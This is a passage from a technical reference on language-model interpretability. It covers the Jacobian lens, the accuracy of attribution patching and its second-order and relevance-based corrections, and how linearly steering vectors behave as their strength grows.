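They also removed the ten strongest lens vectors at every position over a range of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to produce. With the widest range, accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero. The removal hardly affected performance on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification, but translation and summarization got worse.

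### How the lens depends on its design, and where it fails

The results changed little when Gurnee and colleagues held attention weights fixed while computing the Jacobians. Removing the resulting vectors could affect the model's output more than removing those computed without fixed weights. This suggests that the lens mostly captures the information that attention heads move and explains little about why they attend where they do, a limitation it shares with attribution graphs.

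Averaging over ten passages was enough to beat the other two lenses, and using up to 1,000 brought modest gains. The useful part of the Jacobians must therefore recur across texts. It includes more than the identity matrix contributed by the residual connection, because the logit lens already uses that. In Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens and the logit lens have vectors for the same token that are almost at right angles in the first third of the layers. Their cosine similarity rises to about 0.7 a little past the middle of the network and approaches 1 at the end.

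In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or whether they do and the lens fails to read it. In a separate experiment, they blended the input embeddings of two countries. Activations in early layers changed smoothly with the blend, but from about the depth where the lens starts working, activations switched sharply from one country to the other.

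Gurnee and colleagues take this as some evidence that the boundary is a real feature of the model. But the lens could still be failing, because a linear map from an early layer to the output has to cross that sharp switch, where a linear approximation would do badly.

The lens has other limitations at every depth. It has one vector per token, so a word made of several tokens appears as a fragment, such as "black" for "blackmail". It lists concepts without showing how they relate. At some positions the top tokens make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues haven't measured how often this happens. They also don't claim the lens is enough to detect a model's harmful plans, since well-practised behaviour may not involve the lens's vectors.

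### Results from other groups

Gurnee and colleagues released their code, and other groups have used the lens on open models. Yan and colleagues computed it for Qwen3-8B from 200 examples and tried to improve it. They measured the size of the Jacobian for each pair of positions t and t′ and kept only the pairs with the largest. Their score counts the combinations of layer and position at which a known intermediate concept is among the top ten tokens:

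| Pairs kept | Average score over six tasks | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18.7 | 16.6 |
| Largest 20% | 22.1 | 16.4 |
| Largest 10% | 22.0 | 15.8 |
| Largest 1% | 16.5 | 13.3 |

The average improved, but the score for two-step questions did not. Discarding most of the pairs means the matrix is no longer the average Jacobian, so the argument from Stein's result doesn't explain the improvement. Yan and colleagues describe their work as still in progress.

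*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compares the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on Minerva-7B, looking for words that the model represents but suppresses in its answer. Between 61% and 94% of the way through the network, the Jacobian lens found such words on 25 prompts and the logit lens on 21. The results differed on four prompts, and on each of these only the Jacobian lens found such words. If the lenses were equally good, all four differences would favour the same lens one time in eight, so this is weak evidence of an advantage. The Jacobian lens was also slightly ahead at other depths, but those counts come from the same prompts.

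*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports a clearly negative result for models that run the same layers several times. It tests whether asking about a concept makes that concept appear in the lens's output. In a similar test on Sonnet 4.5, "adjective" appeared at three positions in a passage when the question asked for the next word's part of speech, and at none when it asked only for the next word. In the looped models, asking made no difference, and the concepts asked about ranked no better than matched control concepts. The lens result alone can't show whether these models don't represent such concepts in a form they could put into words, or whether the lens can't read them.

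Researchers also use the lens to interpret directions. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) ranks tokens by the dot product of a direction with each lens vector. The dot product gives the average first-order effect of a small change along that direction, so this use of the lens is closer to what a derivative measures than reading a whole activation is.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) studies models trained to have an unusual trait. It combines the average Jacobian of the model before this training with the final matrix of the model after it. This avoids computing a new lens for every trained model, but it assumes that the training left the average Jacobian roughly unchanged.

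## Estimating causal effects from gradients

The Jacobian lens averages over many texts to describe what an activation tends to make a model say. A gradient from a single prompt can instead estimate how much each component contributed to the model's answer on that prompt. Activation patching measures this contribution directly, but it needs a separate forward pass for every component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. (A neuron here is one of the numbers inside an MLP block, counted at each token position.)

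Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, replaces these measurements with a first-order approximation. Let M be a score computed from the model's output, such as the log-probability of the right answer. Let a be a component's activation on the prompt and a′ its activation on a contrasting prompt. The estimated effect of the patch is

∇M(a) · (a′ − a)

For each pair of prompts, a forward pass on each prompt gives the activations, and one backward pass gives the gradients for every component. The number of passes does not depend on the number of components.

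### A patch that is too large for the gradient

Suppose a model has two candidate answers and the right one's logit leads by a. The log-probability of the right answer is then M(a) = log s(a), where s is the logistic function. If a patch raises a from 0 to 4, M rises from −0.693 to −0.018, so the true effect is 0.675.

The slope at 0 is 0.5, so attribution patching gives 0.5 × 4 = 2.0, about three times the true effect. M can't exceed zero, so no patch could have raised it by more than 0.693, but the gradient contains no information about this limit.

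The second derivative at 0 is −0.25. Adding the quadratic term of the Taylor expansion gives

2.0 + ½ × (−0.25) × 4² = 0

The corrected estimate of the patch's effect is zero. The estimate improves if we split the patch into equal sub-steps, recompute both derivatives at the start of each one and add up the results. Two sub-steps give 0.53 and four give 0.64. The error of each sub-step shrinks with the cube of its length, so doubling the number of sub-steps cuts the total error to about a quarter.

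If the patch runs the other way, from 4 to 0, the slope at the start is only 0.018, so the estimate is −0.072, while the true effect is −0.675. The same two activations can thus give an estimate three times too large or nine times too small, depending on which run supplies the gradient.

### Early checks

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) used attribution patching to find circuits, small parts of a model that suffice for a task. It estimated the effect of every connection between components and kept those with the largest estimates. On two of three tasks, the resulting circuits were closer to ones researchers had found by hand than were the circuits found by ACDC, an older method that patches connections one at a time.

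The estimates were poor, explaining only 27% of the variance in the measured effects in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. Syed and colleagues conclude from the best-fitting line's slope of 0.531 that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are.

The slope is weak evidence for this. If the line is an ordinary least-squares fit, its slope equals the correlation (√0.27, or 0.52) times the ratio of the spread of the true effects to the spread of the estimates. That ratio must be about 1.02, so the estimates were about as spread out as the true effects. The slope is below 1 because the estimates and the true effects are imperfectly correlated.

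Syed and colleagues have more direct evidence of overestimation for a few connections with extreme estimates. They gradually moved the activation for each connection from its original value to the patched one. The score changed steeply at first and then more slowly, like log s(a) between 0 and 4, so a line with the initial slope overshoots. But connections picked for their extreme estimates are likely to include overestimates, so these curves may not be typical.

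The gradient is useless for some scores, such as KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the original ones. KL divergence is zero before any patch and can't be negative, so the unpatched run is a minimum, where the gradient is zero. Attribution patching then estimates every component's effect as zero. Syed and colleagues avoided this by using other scores, such as the difference between two logits.

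### Components that attribution patching misses

When researchers search for important components, underestimates do more harm than overestimates. Researchers usually go on to patch only the components with the largest estimates, which reveals any overestimates among them but misses important components with small estimates. Kramár and colleagues looked for such misses in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and found two common causes.

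A gradient can greatly underestimate the effect of a patch when attention is saturated. Suppose an attention head splits its attention between two words, and the correct word's score is 6 higher. The softmax gives that word a weight of 0.998. If a patch changes this difference to −2, the weight falls to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. But the softmax is almost flat at the starting point, so the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.02.

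They fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key (the two vectors whose match determines an attention score) and using the gradient only to estimate how those weights affect the output. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. Attribution graphs freeze the attention weights, so they leave out any effect of changing them.

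The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the score by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total of 0.10. If the linear approximation makes the indirect effect 10% too large, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues use GradDrop, which sets the gradient through one layer's contribution to zero, repeats this for each layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates.

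In the example, leaving out the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 1.00. The component no longer looks unimportant, although the estimate still isn't its total effect. GradDrop can help find important components, but it doesn't measure their total effects, and it requires an extra backward pass for every layer.

Kramár and colleagues examined the three neurons whose ranking GradDrop corrected most. Their direct effects were 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times their total effects. The first two values suggest that the direct and indirect effects cancelled, but the third neuron had no direct effect to cancel. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt. For attention components, most of the improvement came from recomputing the attention weights.

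Even with these fixes, the methods can still miss important components. Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the remaining components and compare the effects of subsets with and without a given component. If the components' effects are roughly additive, this gives an upper confidence limit on the largest effect missed. They evaluate all these methods by how quickly each finds the most important components, and present no evidence about how accurate the estimated effect sizes are.

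### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, set out to explain the errors in size. Let z be a neuron's input, f its activation function and g the rest of the network, so that M = g(f(z)). The second derivative of M with respect to z is

M″ = g′f″ + g″(f′)²

The term with f″ comes from the neuron's own curvature, and the term with g″ comes from the curvature of everything after it. Zhang and Wang argue that the curvature of the rest of the network dominates. In three model families, M″ was 2 to 66 times as large as f″, and their correlation was 0.04. Correcting the estimates with f″ gave errors above 750%, which was worse than not correcting them.

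Zhang and Wang compare M″ with f″ alone, but the neuron's contribution to M″ is g′f″. Since g′ varies in size and sign across neurons, it could account for part of the missing correlation.

Other results in their paper suggest that the claim is wrong for neurons. Patching a neuron's input and patching its output have the same true effect, because the same value reaches the rest of the network. The estimates differ because the linear approximation has to cover the activation function only when the input is patched. The median error was 35.4% for inputs and 6.2% for outputs in Pythia-2.8B, and 35.2% and 4.3% in Pythia-410M. Most of the error for inputs therefore comes from the activation function, and patching outputs avoids it without extra computation. Kramár and colleagues had patched outputs for this reason.

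The claim is more convincing for attention heads. A matrix maps a head's output linearly into the residual stream, so any error must arise later in the model. The choice of score can also contribute to the error. For neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, the error was 33% when Zhang and Wang scored the answer by its logit and 41% when they used its log-probability, which adds the curvature of the final softmax.

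### Second-order corrections

Zhang and Wang correct the estimate by adding ½ dᵀHd, where d = a′ − a. The Hessian H is too large to write out, but computing the product Hd takes only one more backward pass, through the gradient calculation. In practice, the corrected estimate takes about 2.8 times as long as plain attribution patching. Zhang and Wang use several sub-steps for large patches, as in the example with log s(a).

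Integrated gradients is an alternative that needs no second derivatives. It averages the gradient at several points between a and a′ and multiplies it by a′ − a. With enough points, this gives the exact effect of the patch. In the example, using gradients at two points, 1 and 3, gives 0.63. Four second-order sub-steps give almost the same estimate but need four times as many backward passes.

Zhang and Wang tested these methods on three tasks. In the indirect-object task, the model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The contrasting prompt swaps the names. In the other two tasks, the model completes a fact or names a year later than a given one, and the contrasting prompt replaces one token with a random one. The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage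 of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| GPT-2, later year | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
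| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |

The correction works very well for indirect objects in GPT-2 and Llama. In Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubles the error, because the patches are so large that the quadratic term overshoots, as it does in the example. Using five steps makes the error only slightly lower than it is with no correction.

Nothing reduces the error much on facts, which is puzzling. If the score is a smooth function of the activation, the error of integrated gradients should approach zero as the number of points grows. But for indirect objects in Pythia-410M, the error was 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35. Either the score jumps between the sampled points, or the estimates differ from the measured effects for a reason other than curvature, such as numerical precision. Using more points would eventually fix the first problem but not the second.

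Zhang and Wang did not run integrated gradients on Llama because it would have taken about 25 days on one GPU for each task. The method computes gradients at ten points for each of 1,024 heads, which requires 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Patching every head directly would take only 1,024 forward passes, so this version of integrated gradients is useful as a benchmark but doesn't save compute.

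The second-order correction is faster because one calculation covers all components. Zhang and Wang multiply the Hessian for all components by the vector of all their patches and take each component's share of the result. But each share then includes interactions with the other patches, which don't affect the result when only one component is patched. For example, if M = xy and both variables start at 0, raising x to 1 while y stays at 0 has no effect on M, but if the patches raise both to 1, this method assigns each a correction of ½. The table compares the estimates with patches of single heads, so that comparison would include any error from this shortcut.

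### Deciding which estimates to trust

The quadratic term can also serve as a warning. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score,

R = |dᵀHd| / (2|estimate|)

which is the size of the second-order correction relative to the first-order estimate. Despite its name, a high value means that the estimate is unreliable. In the example with log s(a), the correction is −2.0 and the estimate 2.0, so R = 1.0. The actual error is 1.325, or 66% of the estimate.

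Zhang and Wang used the score to detect relative errors above 50% in 3,600 estimates for Pythia-410M. A threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of these errors (recall) and flagged 40% of all estimates, but only 36% of the flagged estimates had errors that large (precision). These figures imply that about 16% of all estimates had such errors, compared with only about 3% of the unflagged ones. The score is therefore much more reliable when it leaves an estimate unflagged than when it flags one, which suits a procedure that rechecks every flagged estimate.

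For example, one head in GPT-2 that detects repeated words has the seventh-largest effect on the indirect-object task, at 0.765. Attribution patching estimates this effect at 0.174 and ranks the head 27th, so someone who patched only the top 20 would miss it. The head's reliability score of 1.32 is well above the threshold. The second-order correction raises the estimate to 0.404, which is only about half the true effect but enough to rank the head 12th.

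Across all heads, the correction hardly changed the rank correlation with the true effects (Kendall's τ was 0.568 before and 0.567 after). But it raised the overlap between the estimated and true top ten from 80% to 90%. Changes near the cutoff matter most when choosing which heads to include in a circuit.

### Changing the backward pass

Other methods also use a single backward pass, as attribution patching does, but change the rules for computing it. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, 2025) replaces the derivatives with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that divides the output's score among the inputs of each layer in turn. Its rules can make the shares add up to the score being divided. For a function f with a single input x, this requires the coefficient f(x)/x instead of the derivative. For Swish, this coefficient is s(x), which Golden also holds fixed in the frozen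 linear form.

This factor gives the wrong slope for small changes, but patches are often large. If a patch moves the input of Swish from 2 to 0, the output falls by 1.76. The frozen factor predicts this drop exactly, while the derivative predicts 2.18.

Freezing a factor can also help with normalization. RMSNorm turns (1, 0) into (1.41, 0) and (0, 1) into (0, 1.41), so patching from the first input to the second removes the first entry of the output and adds the second. The derivative at (1, 0) predicts the new second entry but no change in the first, because shrinking the first entry slightly also shrinks the divisor in proportion. The two inputs have the same length, so the divisor is the same for both, and holding it fixed gives the exact result. Kramár and colleagues think freezing the divisor would improve estimates for patches of the whole residual stream, but they left the test to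 later work.

Rezaei Jafari's method, RelP, can be far more accurate than attribution patching, which uses the plain gradient. For patches of MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large on the indirect-object task, the correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP.

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) describe a problem they call attention self-repair in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two words that both have the value 1. Lowering the attention score of one word shifts attention to the other, so the output stays at 1. The gradient with respect to each score is therefore zero, even though the output depends on having at least one of the two words.

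Their method, GIM, counteracts this by changing the gradient of the softmax. It also holds the normalization divisors fixed and normalizes the gradients. It is meant for finding circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour, where many components change at once. When only one attention score is patched, however, the correct estimate is zero, so a method that raises the estimate makes it less accurate.

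This probably explains part of GIM's poor results in Zhang and Wang's tests, which patch single heads. GIM did significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On GPT-2 with the indirect object task, GIM's error was 54.7%, compared with 18.1% for attribution patching. But in a separate comparison with 20 prompts on Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the error on attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%, so its effect on single-component estimates also depends on the test.

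Integrated gradients also has a version for joint changes, which moves all components towards their patched values together and requires only one backward pass per point for the whole model. Each component's score then reflects its effect while the others are also changing. On a circuit benchmark, Zhang and Wang's multi-step correction, computed for one connection at a time, beat this version in five of six settings on both of the benchmark's measures. Accurate estimates of isolated effects can evidently be a good basis for choosing a circuit, even though one might expect scores from joint changes to give better circuits.

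### Learning the errors from a few exact patches

Another method keeps the gradient unchanged and measures the error of its estimates on a sample of neurons. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a single prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign. They patch a small sample of neurons, take the median error and add it to the estimates for the unpatched neurons. They use their remaining patching runs on the neurons with the largest estimates.

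The experiments on Gemma-2-9B used 256 exact patches per layer of 14,336 neurons. The average error was 17% to 26% lower on three tasks than when the same computing time went only to patching the neurons with the largest estimated effects. In Qwen3-32B, the reduction was 14% to 18%. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the gain came from more accurate estimates of the many smaller effects.

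The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, which they had patched anyway, and used it to correct the rest, the error in Gemma almost doubled on two of the three tasks. The median also worked better than the mean, because a few neurons have very large errors that would distort the correction for the others.

Errors also recur from prompt to prompt. For studies that average a component's effect over many prompts, Zhang and colleagues measured the error of the component's estimate on some prompts and used it to correct the average on new ones. On prompts about facts, this reduced the error by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models. Where the correction helps, they project that it starts to save time after 500 to 2,700 prompts. On the indirect-object task, however, it raised the error in Qwen2.5-7B by 52%. The errors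 they measured may not have been typical, because they measured each component mainly on prompts where its estimate was large.

### A model for which the correlation vanishes

Most of these tests use language models and short, controlled prompts. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) applies attribution patching to two models that control robots, GR00T N1.7 and π0.5. Both produce movements from camera images and a written instruction. Wulff and Cangelosi altered the instructions, for instance by using synonyms, reversing directions such as "left" and "right", or deleting the text, and estimated how much each layer's attention output affected the error of the predicted movement. They then patched some of the layers to check the estimates.

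The correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 for π0.5, which is not significantly different from zero. Attribution patching underestimated most effects in π0.5, especially in early layers, where the change passes through more of the network. When the instruction reversed a direction, the estimates for several layers were close to zero or slightly positive, while the true effects were clearly negative. Leaving out these instructions raised the correlation only to 0.097, so they don't fully explain why it was low.

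Kramár and colleagues had advised patching large components directly, because bigger changes are more likely to leave the range where the gradient is accurate. In both models here, the patches replace the attention output of a whole layer, and the score is a squared error, which is curved even when the movement responds linearly to the patch. However, the models differ in how the instruction reaches the part that produces movements, and Wulff and Cangelosi suspect a threshold or saturation in π0.5 but have not located one. It became clear only from the exact patches which model the attribution scores fitted.

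## How far a steering vector can be pushed

Anyone who steers a model chooses how hard to push by setting the multiplier α on the steering vector v. People often justify steering by arguing that the direction of v encodes a concept and that the rest of the network responds linearly to a push along v, so that doubling α doubles the effect.

Experimenters usually have evidence that the model encodes the concept along v, such as a linear readout that detects the concept or a single addition of v that changes the output as intended. Neither result shows how the output changes as more of v is added, because a readout doesn't involve the later layers and a single addition tests only one strength.

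*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) shows that a more accurate probe can give a less effective steering vector. Its steering vectors come from probes for five traits. The probe for risk calibration was more accurate than the one for deference (R² of 0.795 against 0.737). Steering worked for deference, but pushing along the risk vector only made the model ask the user less often, and it took no other action instead.

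### A radius from three derivatives

How far the linear claim holds depends on the response along v. Let g be the slope of the output along the direction, h the second derivative and t the third. After a push of size r, the output has changed by about

g r + ½ h r² + t r³/6

The linear claim keeps only the first term. Suppose we tolerate quadratic and cubic terms that add up to a fraction τ of the linear one. Dividing through by r, the largest acceptable push satisfies

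|h| r/2 + |t| r²/6 = τ|g|

This is a quadratic equation, and its positive solution is

r = (−3|h| + √(9h² + 24|t|τ|g|)) / (2|t|)

With g = 1, h = 0.5, t = 0.3 and τ = 0.5, r is about 1.53. At that distance the linear term is 1.53, the quadratic term 0.59 and the cubic term 0.18, so the last two add up to half of the first.

Using absolute values makes the radius a conservative estimate. If t were −0.3, the quadratic and cubic terms would partly cancel, and the error at the same distance would be 27% instead of 50%.

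The radius can also be too large, because the formula ignores every term beyond the cubic. The function s + s⁴ has g = 1, h = 0 and t = 0 at the origin, so the formula sets no limit on the push. But a push of 1 raises the output by 2, twice the linear prediction. The stable regions that Janiak and colleagues found, which end in a sudden change, could cause the same failure. The bound with the constant L avoids this problem because L limits the whole error, but L is hard to find for a real network. The three derivatives need only about one pass of automatic differentiation each.

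### The radius in eight language models

*A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tests this radius on eight models. Six are transformers from the Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Pythia families, with up to 3 billion parameters. The other two are Mamba models, which are state-space models that carry information forward in a fixed-size state and have no attention. The post uses 120 inputs per model, seven methods of finding directions, and random directions as a baseline. For each direction and input, it compares the predicted radius with the largest push that passed a test of linearity in actual runs.

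Across models, predicted and measured radii correlated at 0.49 to 0.80 on the examples where both could be resolved, so the formula helps tell long radii from short ones. It isn't clear how much the curvature terms contribute. They clearly improved on a prediction from the slope alone only in Gemma, and there were too few samples to tell for Pythia and Mamba.

At a multiplier of 1, which the post describes as common in steering papers, the linear claim usually failed. Across 43 combinations of model, layer and method, the median failure rate was 92% of inputs, with a range of 52% to 100%. A summary of the data from all eight models gave a median of 89.2%.

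These figures are for the model's loss, which can be strongly curved even when the logits are linear, so some of the failures may come from the loss rather than the layers. The methods also produce vectors of different lengths, so a multiplier of 1 is a different distance for each method.

The author also tested attribution patching at the same multiplier in three model families. The first-order estimates captured 23% to 47% of the true effect, so the pushes had about two to four times the effect that the linear approximation predicted.

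A push outside the radius can still work, as the post's negative result shows. In an unlearning benchmark, the task is to make a model forget dangerous knowledge while keeping its general ability above a set floor. The standard recipe succeeds by pushing along ten directions with one large fixed multiplier. Replacing this multiplier with the radius made the model forget less and lowered its general ability below the floor at every tolerance the post tested.

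The successful multiplier was 3.1 times the radius at the loosest tolerance and 53.7 times at the tightest. The next larger multipliers, 25 to 430 times the radius, also gave results below the floor. There was therefore a limit to how strongly the vector could usefully be applied, but the radius did not predict it.

Surprisingly, a recipe with gentler pushes did more damage. This may be because the radius grows with the slope g, so it allows the largest pushes in the directions where the loss changes fastest. The formula describes the shape of a response but doesn't account for whether the response is wanted.

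The toy network from the start of this reference outputs σ(20(s − 0.5)), and its linearity radius at s = 0 and τ = 0.5 is 0.04. The push of 1 that switches the output on is 25 times as large as this radius, but it may be exactly what the experimenter wants. Outside the radius, the experimenter can't reliably infer the effect of a large push from that of a small one, and has to measure it.

The author also used the radius to set the size of the push when steering a chat model towards evil, sycophancy and hallucination. On each of 45 prompts, a judge model decided whether this beat the strongest fixed multiplier on both effect and coherence. It did on 37 prompts (82%) when the judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 29 (64%) when it was the steered model itself, and on 21 (47%) when it was a small Mistral model. This is weak support for setting pushes this way, because the result depends heavily on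 the judge and the strongest multiplier is easy to beat. The whole study is also one author's forum post, so others need to replicate its results.

### Measured dose-response curves

A model's behaviour would not change in proportion to steering strength even if every logit did. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove this in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* for a simplified language model. Its logits are a matrix times the activation, so adding a steering vector v scaled by α changes each logit by a fixed amount per unit of α.

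Suppose a model chooses between "ecstatic", "happy" and "fine", with logits of 0, 2 and 3. Each unit of steering towards joy adds 2, 1 and 0 to these logits. The probability of "happy" rises from 26% without steering to 45% at a steering strength of α = 1.5, then falls to 12% at α = 4 as "ecstatic" overtakes it. The combined probability of the two joyful words rises from 29% to 58%, 84% and 99% at α = 1, 2 and 4. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that, in their model, the probability of most single words peaks at some steering strength, and the total probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve.

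Their result for the average loss fits the linear argument less well. Near α = 0, steering raises the loss in proportion to α², with no linear term, because they assume a perfectly trained model, which is already at the minimum of its loss. The slope g is then zero, so the first-order estimate of the change in loss is also zero, and the linearity radius for the loss is zero at any tolerance.

In a real transformer, the curves also flatten out when α is very large. The term αv is then much larger than the rest of the activation, so the final normalization brings the logits close to those of v alone, and the output no longer depends on the prompt.

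Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models and twelve concepts, such as joy and depression. The loss on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped near α = 0 and levelled off for large pushes in every model. They measured how often a concept appeared by sampling 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength and used another model to judge them. Most curves of concept frequency against strength were S-shaped. The exceptions occurred where punctuation became the most likely next token and the text broke down.

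One recommended way to choose a steering strength is to find the strength at which the output degenerates, then search below it for the one that makes the concept most present at an acceptable loss. The theory narrows this search, but the search is still necessary, and the best strength varies with the prompt.

Other measured curves are less regular. In the 35B model, the effect on autonomy and deference grew with α until a sudden collapse. For eagerness to use tools, moderate pushes made performance worse, while strong ones led to a new, stable kind of behaviour. For persistence and risk calibration, stronger pushes only suppressed the model's usual behaviour.

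*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* concludes that how far a model can be pushed depends on the direction of the push as well as its size, since the autonomy vector still worked at α = 3 and the deference vector did not. But the deference vector is 2.7 times as long, so the same α gives a push 2.7 times as large, and size alone could explain the difference.

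The useful range of α also differs between models. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steers two models away from sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, and compares the effect with that of ten random vectors. In Gemma, the steering vectors for critical roles were most clearly distinguishable from the random ones at a multiplier of 2,000, while in Qwen some settings already gave degraded results at 500. The study leaves degraded results out of its curves, so the curves understate the decline. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that stronger uniform steering of Qwen3.6-27B raised the cross-entropy and made the text less coherent.

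Steering is hard to compare across settings when its effect is not proportional to its strength. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) examines how steering carries over from chat to agents, and its measurements rule out a proportional response. The ratio of the effects in the two settings therefore depends on the steering strength, and once both effects reach a ceiling, the ratio no longer measures sensitivity. The paper instead compares the settings by how much stronger steering must be in one to match its effect in the other.

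### Inputs that move the wrong way

A vector that works on average can fail on many individual inputs. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), by Braun and four co-authors, tested vectors built from several types of prompt. All the vectors moved the average in the intended direction, but 29% to 43% of the samples moved the opposite way, and about half did on the six datasets that were hardest to steer.

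A steering vector can move some inputs the wrong way even when the push is small enough for the linear approximation to hold. To first order, the effect of adding αv on a given input is α times the dot product of v with the gradient at that input. If the dot product is 3 on one prompt and −1 on another, the average effect is positive, but the second prompt moves the wrong way at every strength, even if both responses are linear. A smaller α would only shrink the wrong effect, because the problem is using one linear map for inputs with different gradients.

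Braun's (2026) thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for predictors of such failures by testing Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable where the activation differences that make up the vector pointed in similar directions, and where activations with and without the behaviour were well separated along the vector.

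Both signs can be measured before anyone steers the model, which makes them useful in practice. Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The measurements fit this claim about encoding, but they don't show whether the later layers respond linearly, since neither sign involves those layers.

Braun also found that different types of prompt produced vectors that pointed in clearly different directions but steered about equally well. So a vector's success doesn't show that the model itself uses that direction for the behaviour. Some of the success may also come from factors unrelated to the behaviour. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes earlier work in which spurious biases contributed substantially to the effect of steering on individual inputs.

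### Removing the most curved part of a vector

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, attribute these failures to curvature. They start from the usual difference of average activations, commonly called contrastive activation addition (CAA). For each task they choose a token that signals the wanted behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, and define the loss as that token's negative log-probability. The second derivatives of the average loss with respect to the steering vector form a matrix, the steering Hessian. Its eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the "sharp" directions, along which small changes to the vector alter the loss most abruptly.

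The matrix is too large to compute in full, so they estimate its leading eigenvectors from 12 prompts, which takes about 40 seconds per layer. They then remove the steering vector's component along the 15 sharpest directions. This component accounts for 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length, which makes it 10% to 22% as long as the vector.

They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal of harmful requests. In 25 comparisons on generated text, the cleaned vector beat the original every time. The effect was largest for refusal:

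| Model and scoring | Unsteered | CAA | Sharp part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mainly keywords | 78% | 36–44% | 88–98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mainly keywords | 62% | 24–52% | 74–76% |
| Mistral-7B, one layer, model as judge | 52% | 68% | 88% |

In Qwen and Llama, a vector meant to increase refusals reduced them. Reversing its sign didn't solve the problem, since at one layer of Qwen the reversed vector brought refusals to only 68%, compared with 98% for the cleaned vector. The gains on sycophancy were much smaller, at 0.01 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

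These comparisons are good evidence that the cleaned vectors steer better, but the evidence that sharp directions reverse behaviour is much weaker. When Azizi and colleagues steered with the sharp component alone, scaled up to full length, 53% to 100% of inputs counted as moving the wrong way, depending on the condition. With random vectors, 60% to 86% did so in most conditions. The formula they give for a wrong-way result compares the probabilities of a wanted and an unwanted token under steering, without subtracting the difference before steering. An input can therefore count as reversed because the unwanted token was already more probable.

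The claimed reduction in curvature also needs care. Azizi and colleagues put it at up to 12 times, with a median of 4, but these numbers are the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the sixteenth largest. That is the reduction for a vector lying entirely along the sharpest direction. A real steering vector has at most about 5% of its squared length in the sharp directions. With a ratio of 4, its curvature before cleaning is at most

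0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15

times the sixteenth eigenvalue, while the guarantee after cleaning is 1. The curvature along the vector may still have fallen a lot, but the ratio doesn't establish it. They also estimated the Hessian at α = 1 and generated text at α = 3 or 5, where their bounds no longer apply. Why the method works so well at those strengths remains open.

### Choosing a direction by its effect on the output

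Steering towards a concept usually disturbs other things too. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, look for the push that changes a concept by a given amount and the rest of the output as little as possible. They measure disturbance by the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after a push d. For small pushes this is about

½ dᵀG d, with G = JᵀFJ

where J is the Jacobian of the remaining layers and F, the Fisher information, describes how sensitive the predicted probabilities are to the final activation. G is closely related to the steering Hessian. Azizi and colleagues show that their matrix is the average of such a product over inputs plus a term for the curvature of the later layers.

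Let q be the gradient of the concept's score. Among all pushes with q·d = ρ, the one with the least disturbance is

d = ρ G⁻¹q / (qᵀG⁻¹q)

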